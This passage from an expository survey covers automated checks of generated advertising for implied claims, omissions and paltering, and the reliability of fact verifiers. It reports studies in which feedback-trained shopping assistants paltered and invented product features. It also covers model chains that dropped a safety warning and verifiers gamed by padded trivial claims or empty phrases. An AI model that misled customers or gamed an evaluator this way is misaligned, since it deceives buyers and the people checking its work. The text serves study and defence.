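Surveys have weaknesses too. Willis and colleagues point out that participants may have no interest in buying the product, and that people asked to read a disclosure may understand it even though real customers would never have read it. The results also depend on the choice of control. Companies and regulators argue about such details at length, and the Kraft court advised the Commission to settle on a consistent method.

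The court nevertheless ruled that the Commission doesn't need a survey when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement. It said implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and allowed regulators to rely on their own reading only for claims near the obvious end. But it also called the policy argument for requiring outside evidence as a rule "compelling".

A shop that generates thousands of advertisements can't survey readers about each one. It could test a recurring pattern, such as a best-case battery figure next to a feature that drains the battery, and apply the result to every product with that pattern. Many omitted qualifiers don't need even this test. The corrected battery line is only five words longer than the original, so adding the condition is easier than arguing about how many readers would have missed it.

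## Finding implied claims and omissions automatically

An editor can correct the battery line in the headphone advertisement by adding five words, but the ordinary procedure can't reveal that the line needs correcting. Splitting the advertisement into claims separates the two lines that mislead together. The verifier then looks for each claim in the record, but never checks whether the advertisement includes the record's entries, such as "20 hours with it on".

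Giving the verifier the whole text solves the splitting problem, but models seem to notice a missing piece less readily than an invented one. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), language models judged worked solutions, some of which lacked a required step while others contained an invented supporting fact. The largest model flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but passed 95.3% of those with a missing step. The models had to decide whether the answer followed, so passing a solution is defensible when the missing step is easy to fill in. But buyers may fill the gaps in an advertisement wrongly, so a checker needs explicit instructions to look for them.

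### A phone advertisement that lost its warning

Omissions were the most common fault in one recent test of model-written advertising. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a chain of three AI agents that turned a technical report into an advertisement. An engineer agent, the only one that saw the report, summarized it. An advertising designer agent then wrote copy from the summary, and a product manager agent polished the copy and released it.

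GPT-5 then compared each final advertisement with the report and scored how far it had drifted, from 1 (fully accurate) to 10. Huang and colleagues ran the chain three times for each of five products, and the average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

One of the products was an invented phone, the Stellar X1. A claim-by-claim check of the designer's copy would have given mixed results:

| Specification | Advertising copy | Likely result of a claim check |
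|---|---|---|
| IP67 water resistance, tested in fresh water, not advised for beach or pool | IP67 water resistance, ready for "life's little accidents" | supported, with the limit missing |
| 15 hours of video under laboratory conditions | 15 hours of video | supported, with the condition missing |
| 10x digital zoom, with loss of quality | 10x digital zoom "without fear of losing quality" | contradicted |

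Someone who reads the copy and takes the phone into a swimming pool could ruin it, although the water-resistance rating is correct.

Huang and colleagues suggest that such drift happens because the later agents can't see the original report. That explains why the product manager didn't restore the warning, but not why the designer left it out, since the engineer's summary did mention pools and the ocean. When the product is a phone, it would be easy to give every agent the specification sheet. This would help an agent whose job is to check, but one writing appealing copy may well drop the warning anyway.

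Across all the products, the researchers counted 61 faults, or about four per advertisement. There were 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, three misrepresentations and two fabrications, so a checker that looked only for invented features could have found at most two of the faults.

The simplest way to find omissions is to give a model both documents in full and a scoring guide that names omission as a fault, as was done with GPT-5. But under that guide a missing constraint scores 4 to 6 and a fabrication scores 9 or 10, so an invented colour option counts as worse than a missing warning about swimming pools. A single score also doesn't show an editor which line to change. The procedures below give more specific results.

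### Generating the claims readers would infer

One remedy is to have a language model read the whole advertisement and list what a buyer would conclude from it. The verifier then checks those conclusions along with the stated claims.

The idea comes from political fact-checking. For ClaimDecomp, a 2022 dataset, Chen, Sriram and colleagues had annotators break political claims into yes-or-no questions about what each claim stated and what it implied. For the headphones, a literal question would be "Does the battery last 30 hours?" and an implied one would be "Does it last 30 hours with noise cancelling on?" The annotators could read a professional fact-checker's explanation while they wrote. Models of the time produced sensible questions from the claim alone but struggled to produce the full set.

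De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, describe a newer procedure:

1. The model lists the facts that a sentence states.
2. Without seeing that list, it infers unstated facts, such as causes, consequences, and people's intentions and qualities.
3. It challenges each inference and discards those it considers unsupported, giving a reason.
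4. It tries to correct each discarded inference and challenges the new version. After three rejections, it gives up on that inference.

The researchers ran this on 30 short sentences with two models that are now old, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini. Half of the sentences described social situations, and the other half were shorter and more factual. They then compared the results with answers from 280 people.

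People accepted most of the models' final statements, removing between 3% and 14% on average, depending on the model and the set of sentences. They also added many of their own. For the social sentences, GPT-4o mini produced a median of six statements, and people added a median of 16. This comparison favours the people, since a dozen or more of them answered questions about each sentence. Still, no more than 12.5% of their additions matched a candidate the model had discarded, so the models had mostly not generated these inferences.

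The models were also stricter than people about the social sentences. Mistral rejected 22.5% of the candidate statements for these sentences, while the majority of people rejected 7.0%. People were stricter about the factual sentences than about the social ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for the factual sentences.

The models had particular trouble with the order of events. When asked how two events in a social sentence related in time, they answered "no clear relation" in 33.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% for people. The earlier sentence about John, who has a fight with Marilyn and decides to end the relationship, misleads by implying that the fight came first. A model that finds no clear order in the sentence would not generate that claim, so the verifier would never check it.

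An editor should therefore take seriously an implication that a model lists, such as "30 hours with noise cancelling on", but a list with nothing troubling in it is weak evidence that readers will draw no false conclusions. Current models probably find more implications than these two did, but De Santis and colleagues' results are a good reason to test a new model against real readers before relying on it.

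Advertising also needs a different challenge step. De Santis and colleagues wanted sound inferences, so their model discarded those that the sentence didn't justify. An advertising checker should find unjustified inferences that many buyers make, so the instruction should be to judge whether a typical buyer would reach the conclusion, even if the text doesn't guarantee it.

If the model can see the product record while it lists the conclusions a buyer might draw from an advertisement, it can look for ones that conflict with the record. It will probably find more of them, including some that no buyer would reach. It seems better to show the model only the advertisement at this stage, because that is all a buyer sees, and to give the record to the verifier afterward.

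### Separating explicit from implied support

An entailment classifier can help decide whether an advertisement implies a claim, but most treat support as a single category, so they can't distinguish what a text states from what it suggests.

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, divide the entailment label in two. An explicit entailment follows directly from the words and grammar. An implied entailment requires something more, such as logical reasoning, general knowledge or an understanding of how people talk. The neutral and contradiction labels stay the same. In one of their examples, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. The text explicitly entails that Alex needs to buy a bag and implies that the shop doesn't give bags away.

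The INLI dataset contains 10,000 short texts, each paired with four statements labelled implied, explicit, neutral and contradictory, for a total of 40,000 statements. The material came from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. A language model, Gemini-Pro, turned each item into a text and an implied statement, then altered that statement to make the other three. When three people labelled each of 200 examples, the majority agreed with the dataset's label 93.5% of the time.

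In four older datasets commonly used for training, only 4% to 16% of the supported statements were implied rather than explicit. Classifiers trained on three of these datasets recognized at least 90% of INLI's explicit statements as supported, but only 50% to 53% of its implied ones. Training on the fourth dataset, which was designed to be difficult, raised the figure for implied statements to 71%. Standard classifiers could therefore miss about half of what a text implies.

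Training on INLI helped considerably. The table shows how often models chose the right one of the four labels:

| Model | All statements | Implied statements |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, trained on INLI | 92.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini-Pro, with eight examples | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4, with eight examples | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, with eight examples | 68.6% | 73.8% |

The prompted models are several generations old, so the table is weak evidence of what current models can do. It shows that a small trained classifier could beat much larger general models, at least on texts like those in its training data. This advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. A classifier trained only on conversations was right 69.5% of the time on descriptions of social situations. INLI contains no advertising, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to formal or specialized text.

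A checker could use such a classifier twice for each candidate claim $h$. The first run compares $h$ with the advertisement $T$, and the second compares it with the source $S$. The checker flags $h$ if

$$\text{label}(T, h) = \text{implied} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{label}(S, h) \in \{\text{neutral}, \text{contradiction}\}$$

For "The battery lasts 30 hours with noise cancelling on", the first run should return "implied" and the second "contradiction".

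The outcome of the first run is less certain. Under INLI's written definition, a statement is entailed only if it is definitely correct given the text, and the advertisement doesn't guarantee 30 hours with noise cancelling on. A classifier that applied this definition strictly would label the claim "neutral". But many of INLI's examples are looser. In one, Teresa asks whether Alicia wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies that she could do with a stiff drink. The dataset treats this as implying that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa, although Alicia could add that she plans to drink alone. A classifier that learns from such examples may well label the battery claim as entailed too.

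The distinction is also useful for checking what the advertisement states. For example, the record supports "Active noise cancelling" only by implication. A seller could let explicitly supported claims through and send those with implied support to a reviewer. Treating both as plain support would be riskier, because a verifier that has learned to infer claims from a product record might accept features the seller never listed, such as the "Blue Light Protection" that Xu and colleagues' raters had to reject.

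### Searching the source for what the text leaves out

The procedures so far start from the generated text. An alternative is to start from the source and look for facts that would change a reader's conclusion.

Early work on this problem tried to classify half-truths. *Beware of deception* (Sandeep, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly alter its meaning. One of its examples is the claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a 2023 census. The claim leaves out that the government would provide them.

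The researchers used about 12,800 claims that PolitiFact had rated, and grouped its six ratings into true, half-true and false. Their system first reduced PolitiFact's explanation of each rating to one or two sentences. An entailment model chose the sentence that most clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and the one that was most clearly neutral. The neutral sentence is useful because an omitted fact often neither supports nor contradicts a claim, so a verifier that looks only for support and contradiction would miss it.

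A small language model then labelled the claim using these sentences. Its F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.72 when it used the full explanation. The axes of the published results table appear to be swapped, because the row totals match the numbers of true, half-true and false claims in the test set. If so, the detector found 408 of 481 half-truths but also labelled 96 of 460 true claims half-true.

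These results are hard to apply to advertisements, because the evidence came from fact-checkers who had already found what was missing. One explanation in the data begins "However, the ad exaggerates", which reveals the answer. For this reason, *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), a later study of PolitiFact claims, removes the section that contains the ruling. In a product record, however, "20 hours with it on" is one entry among others, and nothing marks it as the fact that the advertisement should have mentioned.

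Later systems look for the missing fact automatically. The system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news article with related reports and uses a language model to identify what the article leaves out and why. It stores the answer as a category. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as a sentence, which would be more useful to an editor. An editor who is given only the category "Omits a limitation" has to search the specification sheet, but could put "The battery lasts 20 hours with noise cancelling on" straight into the copy.

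*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which studies news previews that mislead by omission, comes closest to the problem of advertising. Its detector compares what someone would understand from the preview alone with what they would understand from the full context. It caught 88% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound ones. General models with extended reasoning tended to catch more misleading previews than those without it, but also raised more false alarms.

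A false-alarm rate of 16% would burden a seller whose advertisements are mostly sound. If 50 advertisements out of 1,000 were misleading and the rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 44 of them and also flag 152 sound ones.

The same comparison of two readings can work for an advertisement and its record:

1. Divide the record into entries, keeping each figure with its conditions.
2. Set aside the entries that the advertisement already states in full.
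3. List questions that a buyer might have, such as "How long will the battery last on a flight?"
4. Answer each question from the advertisement alone, then again with one missing entry added.
5. Flag the entry if the advertisement alone led to a definite answer and the entry changes it.

If $a(q \mid T)$ is the answer to question $q$ from the text $T$, the check flags a missing entry $r$ when

$$a(q \mid T) \neq a(q \mid T, r)$$

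and $a(q \mid T)$ is something other than "the text doesn't say". That condition separates a misleading omission from ordinary silence. An advertisement that doesn't mention charging time gives readers no particular belief about it, so adding the charging time corrects nothing.

This reverse check can find only facts that are in the source, so it would miss the misleading implication of "CFC-free" and any unfavourable studies that a charity's briefing leaves out. Generated implications can still help in these cases. For example, a model might infer from "CFC-free" that rival products contain CFCs. The verifier would then return "not found", which would give a reviewer a reason to check that implication.

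### Labelling the whole text

Another approach skips the separate claims and asks a model whether the text as a whole uses misleading techniques. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true. Their judge, a language model, applies four labels:

- Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but has no substance.
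- Paltering is technically true but omits key context and so misleads.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers and anonymous authorities, such as "may help" or "experts believe".
- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence.

The paltering label adds the most to an ordinary claim check, which should already catch the unverified claims and discards much of the empty rhetoric in its selection step.

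Much of the study uses a simulated shop. An AI assistant has access to up to eight attributes of each of three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying customers, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust, and wanted the cheapest one. Before the training, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 model. Afterwards it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and praised it for being corded and bagless. All of that was accurate, but the assistant didn't mention that this model's filter type was not on record.

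Customer satisfaction rose after the training, and so did the use of all four techniques. Paltering increased by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Outright errors also became more common. When a product lacked the requested feature, one model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards.

To estimate the harm, the researchers related each customer's outcome to the labels on the assistant's answer:

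$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_W W + \beta_P P + \beta_U U + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ measures how well the customer's decision turned out. $E$, $W$, $P$ and $U$ are 1 if the answer contains empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering or unverified claims, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient estimates how much better or worse the outcome was when that technique was present and the others stayed the same. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89 after the training, but the one for unverified claims hardly changed (−0.58 to −0.53). Weasel words and empty rhetoric had no significant effect after the training. If this holds for advertisements, a reviewer with limited time should worry more about misleading true statements than about vague ones.

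The training did not seem to remove the facts from the models. Liang and colleagues measured the correlation $r$ between the probability a model assigned to a statement being true and whether the model asserted it. Their Bullshit Index is $1 - |r|$, so a value near 1 means that the model's assertions are nearly uncorrelated with those probabilities. The index rose by 0.285, mostly because the models stopped stating facts that they still appeared to encode. Asking the same model a separate question, where the answer doesn't have to please a customer, might therefore still produce the correct answer.

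Prompts also had an effect. When GPT-4o mini had to serve both a customer and a company with conflicting interests, which is roughly a copywriter's position, its paltering rose by 9.7%. Asking it to reason before answering raised paltering by 11.5%. In political text, weasel words were the most common technique, appearing in 36% to 83% of answers to questions about political opinions, depending on the model. Misleading language increased when the prompt included a political viewpoint, as a prompt for a campaign statement would. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from no paltering on these questions to paltering in 19% of its answers.

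All of these figures depend on the judge, and people disagree about the labels. Liang and colleagues had ten people assess each of 30 answers for each label. Agreement among them is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Label | Agreement among people | Judge matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% |

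The judge matched the majority every time at least eight of the ten people agreed, but it disagreed with the majority in nine of 30 paltering cases overall. The 83% for weasel words is less impressive than it looks, because one answer was so common that a judge could often match it by chance.

People probably agreed so little about paltering because they saw the customer's question and the assistant's answer, but not the facts that the assistant had. Nobody can reliably tell what a text omits from the text alone. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning first, and 92% of their responses about paltering agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced people, so the result is better evidence that the judge's explanations are convincing than that they are correct.

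For an advertisement, the judge should also receive the product record, and should have to quote both the misleading line and the record entry that corrects it. The instructions are better without the word "intentionally", which appears in the study's definition of paltering, since a text can mislead whatever its writer intended.

### Two checks on the headphone advertisement

Suppose a model reads the headphone advertisement without the record and lists what a buyer would conclude. Done by hand, the check might look like this:

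| Implied claim | Lines behind it | Verdict from the record |
|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts 30 hours with noise cancelling on | "30 hours of battery", "Active noise cancelling" | contradicted |
| You can wear the headphones in heavy rain | "Ready for any weather" | contradicted |
| The headphones are mostly recycled plastic | "Made with recycled plastic" | not found |
| They sound better than other headphones at this price | "The sound you deserve" | not found |

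The implied battery claim reveals a problem that an ordinary claim check misses. The ordinary check passes both lines that imply it, but the verifier can now compare their combined meaning with "20 hours with it on". The implied claim about rain adds little, because the ordinary check already rejects "Ready for any weather".

The claim about sound is probably a false alarm, because few buyers would take such puffery as a comparison with other products. If a checker sent every such inference to a reviewer, it would bring back the vague praise that the selection step had removed. The claim about recycled plastic is a borderline case, because someone would have to ask buyers how much recycled plastic they picture.

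The reverse check starts from the record instead:

| Record entry | Buyer's question | Answer from the advertisement | Answer with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours with noise cancelling on | How long will the battery last on a flight? | 30 hours | 20 hours |
| Splashes only | Can I run in heavy rain with them? | yes | no |
| Ear-cup shell 35% recycled plastic | Are they made of recycled plastic? | yes | partly |

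The check finds the same battery problem and supplies the missing figure. But it could also raise a false alarm. Suppose the record had a fourth entry, "Charging time 3 hours". Asked how long charging takes, the model should answer that the advertisement doesn't give a charging time. But it might guess "about two hours", because many headphones charge that quickly. The entry would then change the answer from two hours to three, and the check would flag an omission that had misled nobody. Requiring the model to quote the line behind each answer would prevent this, because the advertisement has no line about charging time.

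Because the reverse check requires a quoted line, it misses important facts that the text doesn't touch on. Suppose an advertisement for the Stellar X1 didn't mention water at all. No line would imply that the phone is safe in a pool, so the check wouldn't report the missing warning, even though many buyers now expect a phone to survive one. A seller can cover such cases with a short list of entries that every advertisement must include, and a program can check that list without a model having to predict what readers think.

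## How reliable automated verifiers are

Checks of stated claims, implied claims and omissions all end with a verifier's verdict, which can be wrong in two ways. The verifier can flag a claim that the source supports (a false alarm) or pass one that the source doesn't support (a miss). On the standard test, the best verifiers of 2026 still make both errors often.

### How researchers test a verifier

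Researchers pair documents with claims, have people label each claim as supported or unsupported by its document, and compare the verifier's output with those labels.

Simply counting the matches would be misleading, because in many collections the documents support most of the claims. RAGTruth, the largest collection in the standard test, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. A verifier that passed everything would match 92% of the labels without catching a single error. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy:

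$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of supported claims passed} + \text{share of unsupported claims caught}}{2}$$

A verifier that passes every claim gets 100% of the supported claims right and 0% of the unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The standard test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 collections of claims. According to its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all of them. The score is the unweighted average of the 11 balanced accuracies, so the smallest collection, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

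### The best scores in November 2026

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran their system on all 29,320 claims in the test set and compared it with the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026:

| System | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% |
| Clef | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% |

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines the answers of three commercial models from different companies. The other five systems are decision models, which pick an answer from a fixed list and give a probability for it instead of writing text. Several companies released models of this type in 2026.

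The order of these systems means little because only one point separates first place from last, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide.

Progress has also been slow. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model that led the leaderboard when it came out in 2024, has a balanced accuracy of 77.4%. The top score has risen only about two points in the two years since, even though language models have become much better. On ExpertQA, a collection of answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems all score between 59% and 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these claims are no doubt hard to judge, but unreliable labels may also lower the scores.

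### Equal scores, different errors

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which of the two errors a verifier tends to make. On average across the collections, GauntletScore passed 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of its three component models, used alone, passed 89.1% and caught 66.6%. Suppose a seller checks 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported, and these rates carry over:

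| Verifier | Unsupported claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 11 | 172 |
| One component alone | 17 | 104 |

GauntletScore would catch six more unsupported claims but raise 68 more false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile for a medical device maker, but perhaps not for a shop that sells phone cases.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two verifiers' balanced accuracies were statistically indistinguishable (73.3% and 73.8%), but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra passed only 14.1%. Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93. Someone who filters millions of chatbot answers may prefer Jev, but for an advertisement that thousands of people will read, catching more unsupported claims is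 worth the extra cost.

The same version of Jev scored 78.7% on the leaderboard and 73.3% in this comparison. The comparison used a small sample from a different part of the benchmark, with only four unsupported claims from one collection. The wording of the instructions may also have affected the score. A published score is only a rough guide to how a verifier will perform in a new setting.

Do Rosario and Atef tested whether a verifier's confidence could help identify its wrong verdicts. They accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the other claims to GPT-6 Astra. This worked no better than sending a similar share of claims at random, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Agreement between different models looks more useful. When two of GauntletScore's components both confidently found a claim supported, the human label matched in 98.7% of cases, but only a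 fifth of the claims met that condition.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A verifier that disagrees with a label loses points even if the label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens. They drew examples from 14 collections, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. A language model removed statements that could not be checked on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and a program removed statements that nearly copied the document. After balancing the two labels, they had 1,749 examples.

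Checking all of these by hand would have taken too long, so they narrowed them down:

1. Four language models judged every example. The researchers kept the 40% in which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three further automated judges examined the models' reasoning. One asked whether it covered every important part of the statement, one whether it matched the verdict, and one whether each step was sound.
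3. The researchers kept the 344 examples whose reasoning satisfied all three judges.
4. Two researchers examined each of these, which took about four minutes per example.

Of the 344 examples, 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. The models had made a mistake in the other 68. Wrong or ambiguous labels therefore affected 276 of the 1,749 examples, or 16%. The researchers also found the task hard. Their first judgements agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they reviewed many of the disagreements.

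They sorted the ambiguous examples by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | the statement gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
| Language | 29.6% | a key word has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | the reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numbers | 10.1% | the document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
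| Other | 2.5% | |

In the headphone advertisement, "Made with recycled plastic" would fall under language, and "Ready for any weather" would fall under knowledge if the record said only "IPX4".

Many of the wrong labels marked supported statements as unsupported. In AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, the number of supported statements rose from 47 to 62 after the corrections, so at least 15 had been mislabeled. GauntletScore's largest lead over its rivals comes from this collection, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and one of its components caught 21. If many of those 57 labels are also wrong, some of the extra catches are false alarms. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% figure to the full collections, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first. Even so, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one verifier is better than another.

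### How cleaning changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues tested 12 language models and the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. They left four of the language models out of the ranking because those four had helped find the faulty labels. The scores below are macro F1. The last column excludes the ambiguous examples and uses the corrected labels.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
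|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The other four models stayed in sixth through ninth place. Someone who trusted the original labels would have concluded that MiniCheck was a better verifier than o1, a much larger model trained to reason.

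However, the cleaning may have favoured large language models. The researchers used four such models to choose which labels to re-examine, so a wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the data. Leaving those four out of the ranking reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it, because other large models are likely to make similar mistakes.

The same selection affects the scores on the ambiguous examples, where MiniCheck got 30.9 and o1 only 9.4. An example could enter this set only if a language model had disagreed with its label, which partly explains the language models' low scores. The rate of agreement between models is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear examples but on only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. If two good models disagree about a claim in an advertisement, the wording may be unclear, and an editor could revise it instead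 of looking for a third opinion.

### Where the small model fell behind

Seo and colleagues also added nine worked examples to the language models' instructions. This improved nearly all of them, and o1 became the best verifier overall. MiniCheck came close to it on ordinary documents but not on harder material:

| Source of the examples | o1 with worked examples | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 85.4 | 82.0 |
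| SciFact (scientific claims) | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| Hover (facts from several documents) | 85.3 | 74.9 |
| CoverBench (complex material, including tables) | 75.1 | 59.3 |

To see whether training could close the gap, the researchers generated 25,200 examples that required a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. A small model scored 66.0 on CoverBench and 81.0 on Hover when its training data included these examples, compared with 58.5 and 75.6 when it did not.

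The CoverBench result matters for sales text because product records are often tables or structured data files. Checking "30 hours of battery" requires only one row, so a small model should usually manage it. Checking "our longest-lasting headphones" requires the battery figures for the whole product range, so a seller would do better with a larger model or a program that compares the figures directly.

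### Phrases without content

A verifier can also match human labels for the wrong reasons. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether verifiers respond to surface features of a text, such as how many words it shares with its source. They examined six, including an entailment model, an early version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o mini with written instructions.

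One study trained a very simple classifier on surface features alone and called an example easy if the classifier predicted the human label confidently and correctly. All six verifiers tested did best on the easy examples and worse on those the classifier got wrong. Persuasive text probably contains many hard examples, since copywriters try not to repeat the specification sheet.

Next, they looked for phrases that were unusually common in summaries with high scores. One was the fragment "the document discusses". When they submitted it in place of a summary, four of the six verifiers scored it over 0.2 higher than the real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to the end of a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, chosen because it was striking, adding the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water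 has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

These phrases had little effect on GPT-4o mini's scores, and it reliably scored corrected summaries above faulty ones. But it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, so it should have scored summaries that matched the altered article higher. In 3.1% of cases, it gave a higher score to a summary that was true but unsupported by the article. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

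That effect is small but could matter to a seller whose product has changed. If last year's headphones were famous for a 40-hour battery, a verifier trained on text about them might accept "40 hours" even though the new record lists 30. Requiring the verifier to quote the record and checking the quotation with a program would catch most such errors.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Splitting a text into claims partly protects against empty phrases such as "the document discusses", because the splitter should discard them or at least separate them from the preceding claim. But splitting also gives writers another way to raise the factual precision score, by adding claims that nobody would dispute.

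The record supports three of the four claims in the headphone advertisement, a factual precision of 75%. Suppose the model also writes "They have a battery. They have ear cups. The ear cups have a shell." The record supports all three added claims, so factual precision rises to six out of seven, or 86%, even though the advertisement still contains the false claim "Ready for any weather."

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far this can go. They trained two language models to write biographies full of obvious facts, and then to write biographies that repeated the same easy facts in different words. They scored the results with FActScore:

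| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model, has very little information about most of the people in the test. Its text still scored far higher than Mistral's normal biographies because it consisted of sentences that are true of almost anyone.

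Core, their remedy, works between splitting and verification. It chooses which claims count, using two rules. If one claim entails another, only one of the two can count. Among the sets of claims that this rule allows, Core picks the most informative. If $x_i$ is 1 when claim $i$ counts and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ measures how informative the claim is, Core chooses the values of $x_i$ that maximize

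$$\sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \leq 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j$$

A further condition limits the share of chosen claims that the original text doesn't entail, since splitters sometimes add things.

To measure informativeness, someone first lists statements that are true of nearly everything in the category, such as "this person exists" for biographies. A model then estimates the probability of each claim $c$ given each such statement $h$, and the weight is

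$$w(c) = \min_h \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

Core gives a near-zero weight to any claim that is almost certain given one of these statements. In practice, it drops claims that the list entails.

For the headphones, the list might include "these headphones have ear cups" and "the ear cups have a shell", which would remove two of the added claims. "They have a battery" follows from "The battery lasts 30 hours", so only the claim about battery life would count. Factual precision would return to 75%.

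A seller who acts on each rejected claim separately doesn't need this protection against padding. Padding matters more when someone uses the score to compare or train copywriting models, because a model can learn to pad if padding raises its score.

### Have newer verifiers overcome these weaknesses?

The experiments by Ramprasad and Wallace and by Jiang and colleagues used models that are several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence about current verifiers. Two papers from September 2026 revisit the underlying questions. *Can We Trust the Judges?* alters answers, for example by paraphrasing them without changing their meaning, to test methods of evaluating factuality. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* tests whether models base their verdicts on the evidence they receive, but the general models it examines,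 such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are not current either.

The 2026 leaderboard scores don't measure whether empty phrases such as "the document discusses" affect a verifier's verdicts. LLM-AggreFact contains ordinary claims without added phrases, so a decision model could score 79% on it and still be affected by them. A seller can test this in an afternoon by adding an empty phrase to each of 50 claims that the verifier has rejected and counting how many verdicts change.

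Core's padding method would probably still inflate any score that counts all claims equally, even with a perfect verifier, because the added claims are supported and the weakness is in the scoring formula.

People can also deliberately try to fool a verifier. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, concludes that existing systems remain vulnerable to such attacks.

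### Two verifiers on the same claims

Some researchers use two verifiers because any one is unreliable. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) did this in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, a September 2026 audit of Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit comments. They split answers into claims and checked 2,000 of the claims with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and, separately, with GPT-4o mini.

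Each verifier compared every claim with three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it listed as sources but didn't quote, and eight similar comments from the same discussions that were not shown to the user. A claim counted as unsupported only if the verifier found no support for it in any of the three sets.

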